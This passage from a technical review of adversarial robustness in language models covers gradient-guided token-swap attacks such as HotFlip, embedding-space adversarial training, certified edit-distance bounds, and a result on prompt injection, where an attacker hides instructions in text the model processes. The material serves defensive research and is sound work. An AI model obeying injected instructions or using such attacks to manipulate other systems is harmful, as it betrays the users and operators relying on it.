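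Islam and colleagues describe three ranges of perturbation size. Below about $10^{-10}$ in their Llama example, the output typically didn't change at all. Just above that, rounding error dominated, and directions with very different singular values gave similar ratios of output change to input change. At 0.1, directions with large singular values produced the largest changes. The first two ranges extend to larger perturbations in the 16-bit format bfloat16, where adjacent representable numbers near 0.01 are about $6\times10^{-5}$ apart.

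Rounding can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and tested a grid of perturbations of up to $10^{-8}$ in each of two directions. About 16% of neighbouring grid points gave different top tokens. This matters for reproducing a model's output on different hardware, and it might contribute to failures in systems of several AI agents. Islam and colleagues conclude that it explains the failure rates of 23% and 31% in two such systems, but they did not test this experimentally.

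Islam and colleagues provide evidence about very small continuous changes, and mainly warn against estimating gradients with steps that are too small. They don't show that a word-level attacker benefits from rounding, and they leave the link with adversarial attacks to future work.

Larger random changes can be harmless. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to every token's embedding and finds that the reasoning stays coherent, even when it restarts from a sensitive position. As with images, random noise can miss the direction an attacker would choose.

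### Searching for harmful words

Gradients can guide an attack on text even though tokens can't be changed continuously. HotFlip (2018) ranks every possible replacement for a token by $g\cdot(e'-e)$, an estimate of how much the replacement would increase the loss. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method on four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. They picked positions at random, shortlisted the 50 tokens with the highest estimates, then ran the model on each and kept the most harmful. In all six models, the tokens chosen this way did more damage than random tokens at the same positions.

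The attack used the best of 50 candidates while the control used one random token, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gradient itself helped. The best of 50 random tokens would have been a fairer control. The attack also isn't a true worst case, since it doesn't search over which positions to change. Still, the comparison shows that searching finds text changes that random replacement misses, which supports the claim about worst-case word changes more directly than any of the bounds above.

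Chan and colleagues also measured unoptimised changes. The table gives GPT-2's average loss per token on Wikipedia text, which was 3.92 before any change.

| Replacement | 5% replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 |

Substituting synonyms raised the loss by about a third as much as substituting random tokens. Measuring sensitivity with random tokens would therefore overstate the effect of harmless rewording, and could still understate how much an attacker can raise the loss.

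*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) avoids embeddings by defining Lipschitz constants in terms of edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sentence into another. If one edit can change a logit difference by at most 0.8 and the margin is 2, two edits can't change the prediction. Such a constant directly bounds the effect of worst-case edits, whereas ART's strong results against word-replacement attacks, even if they hold up, don't prove robustness.

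### Does robustness to embedding changes carry over to text?

Searching for harmful text during training is slow, so researchers often perturb embeddings instead. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the usual method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an embedding perturbation that makes a harmful answer more likely, and training then teaches the model to respond harmlessly despite it. A second loss preserves the model's usefulness on ordinary requests.

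*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) cites 2024 work by Xhonneux and colleagues in which training on embedding attacks considerably improved robustness to text attacks, using a small fraction of the usual compute. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) points to the in-context-learning theory as a partial explanation of why the benefit carries over from embedding attacks to text attacks.

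*MixAT* (2025) reports that models trained only on continuous perturbations remain vulnerable to stronger text attacks. It therefore perturbs the embeddings of adversarial texts, so that training covers regions around actual attacks, which may lie far from the embeddings of the original request.

*SecPO* (2026) reports a more negative result for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six configurations of embedding attacks, varying where the perturbation was applied and how long the search ran. Attacks succeeded more often after all six (2.2% to 7.0% of the time) than after training on a fixed set of text examples (1.8%), although that low baseline left little room for improvement.

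Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested transfer more broadly. Their models score texts, either to rank search results or to judge a chatbot's answers, so an attack succeeds if it gives a bad text too high a score. They trained models on embedding perturbations, gradient-guided token swaps, typing errors, inserted text or paraphrases, then attacked them with several kinds of edits. The attack search tried up to 256 candidates at each of 512 steps, because a smaller search could make a model look more robust than it is.

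Training against one kind of change often failed to protect against another. Combining training methods could protect a model better than any single method, even against the attack that method targeted. Tamber and colleagues found that training on embedding perturbations or token swaps did not prepare models well for inserted text. Inserting a sentence adds tokens and shifts the later ones, so no ball around the original embeddings contains the new input, however large the radius.
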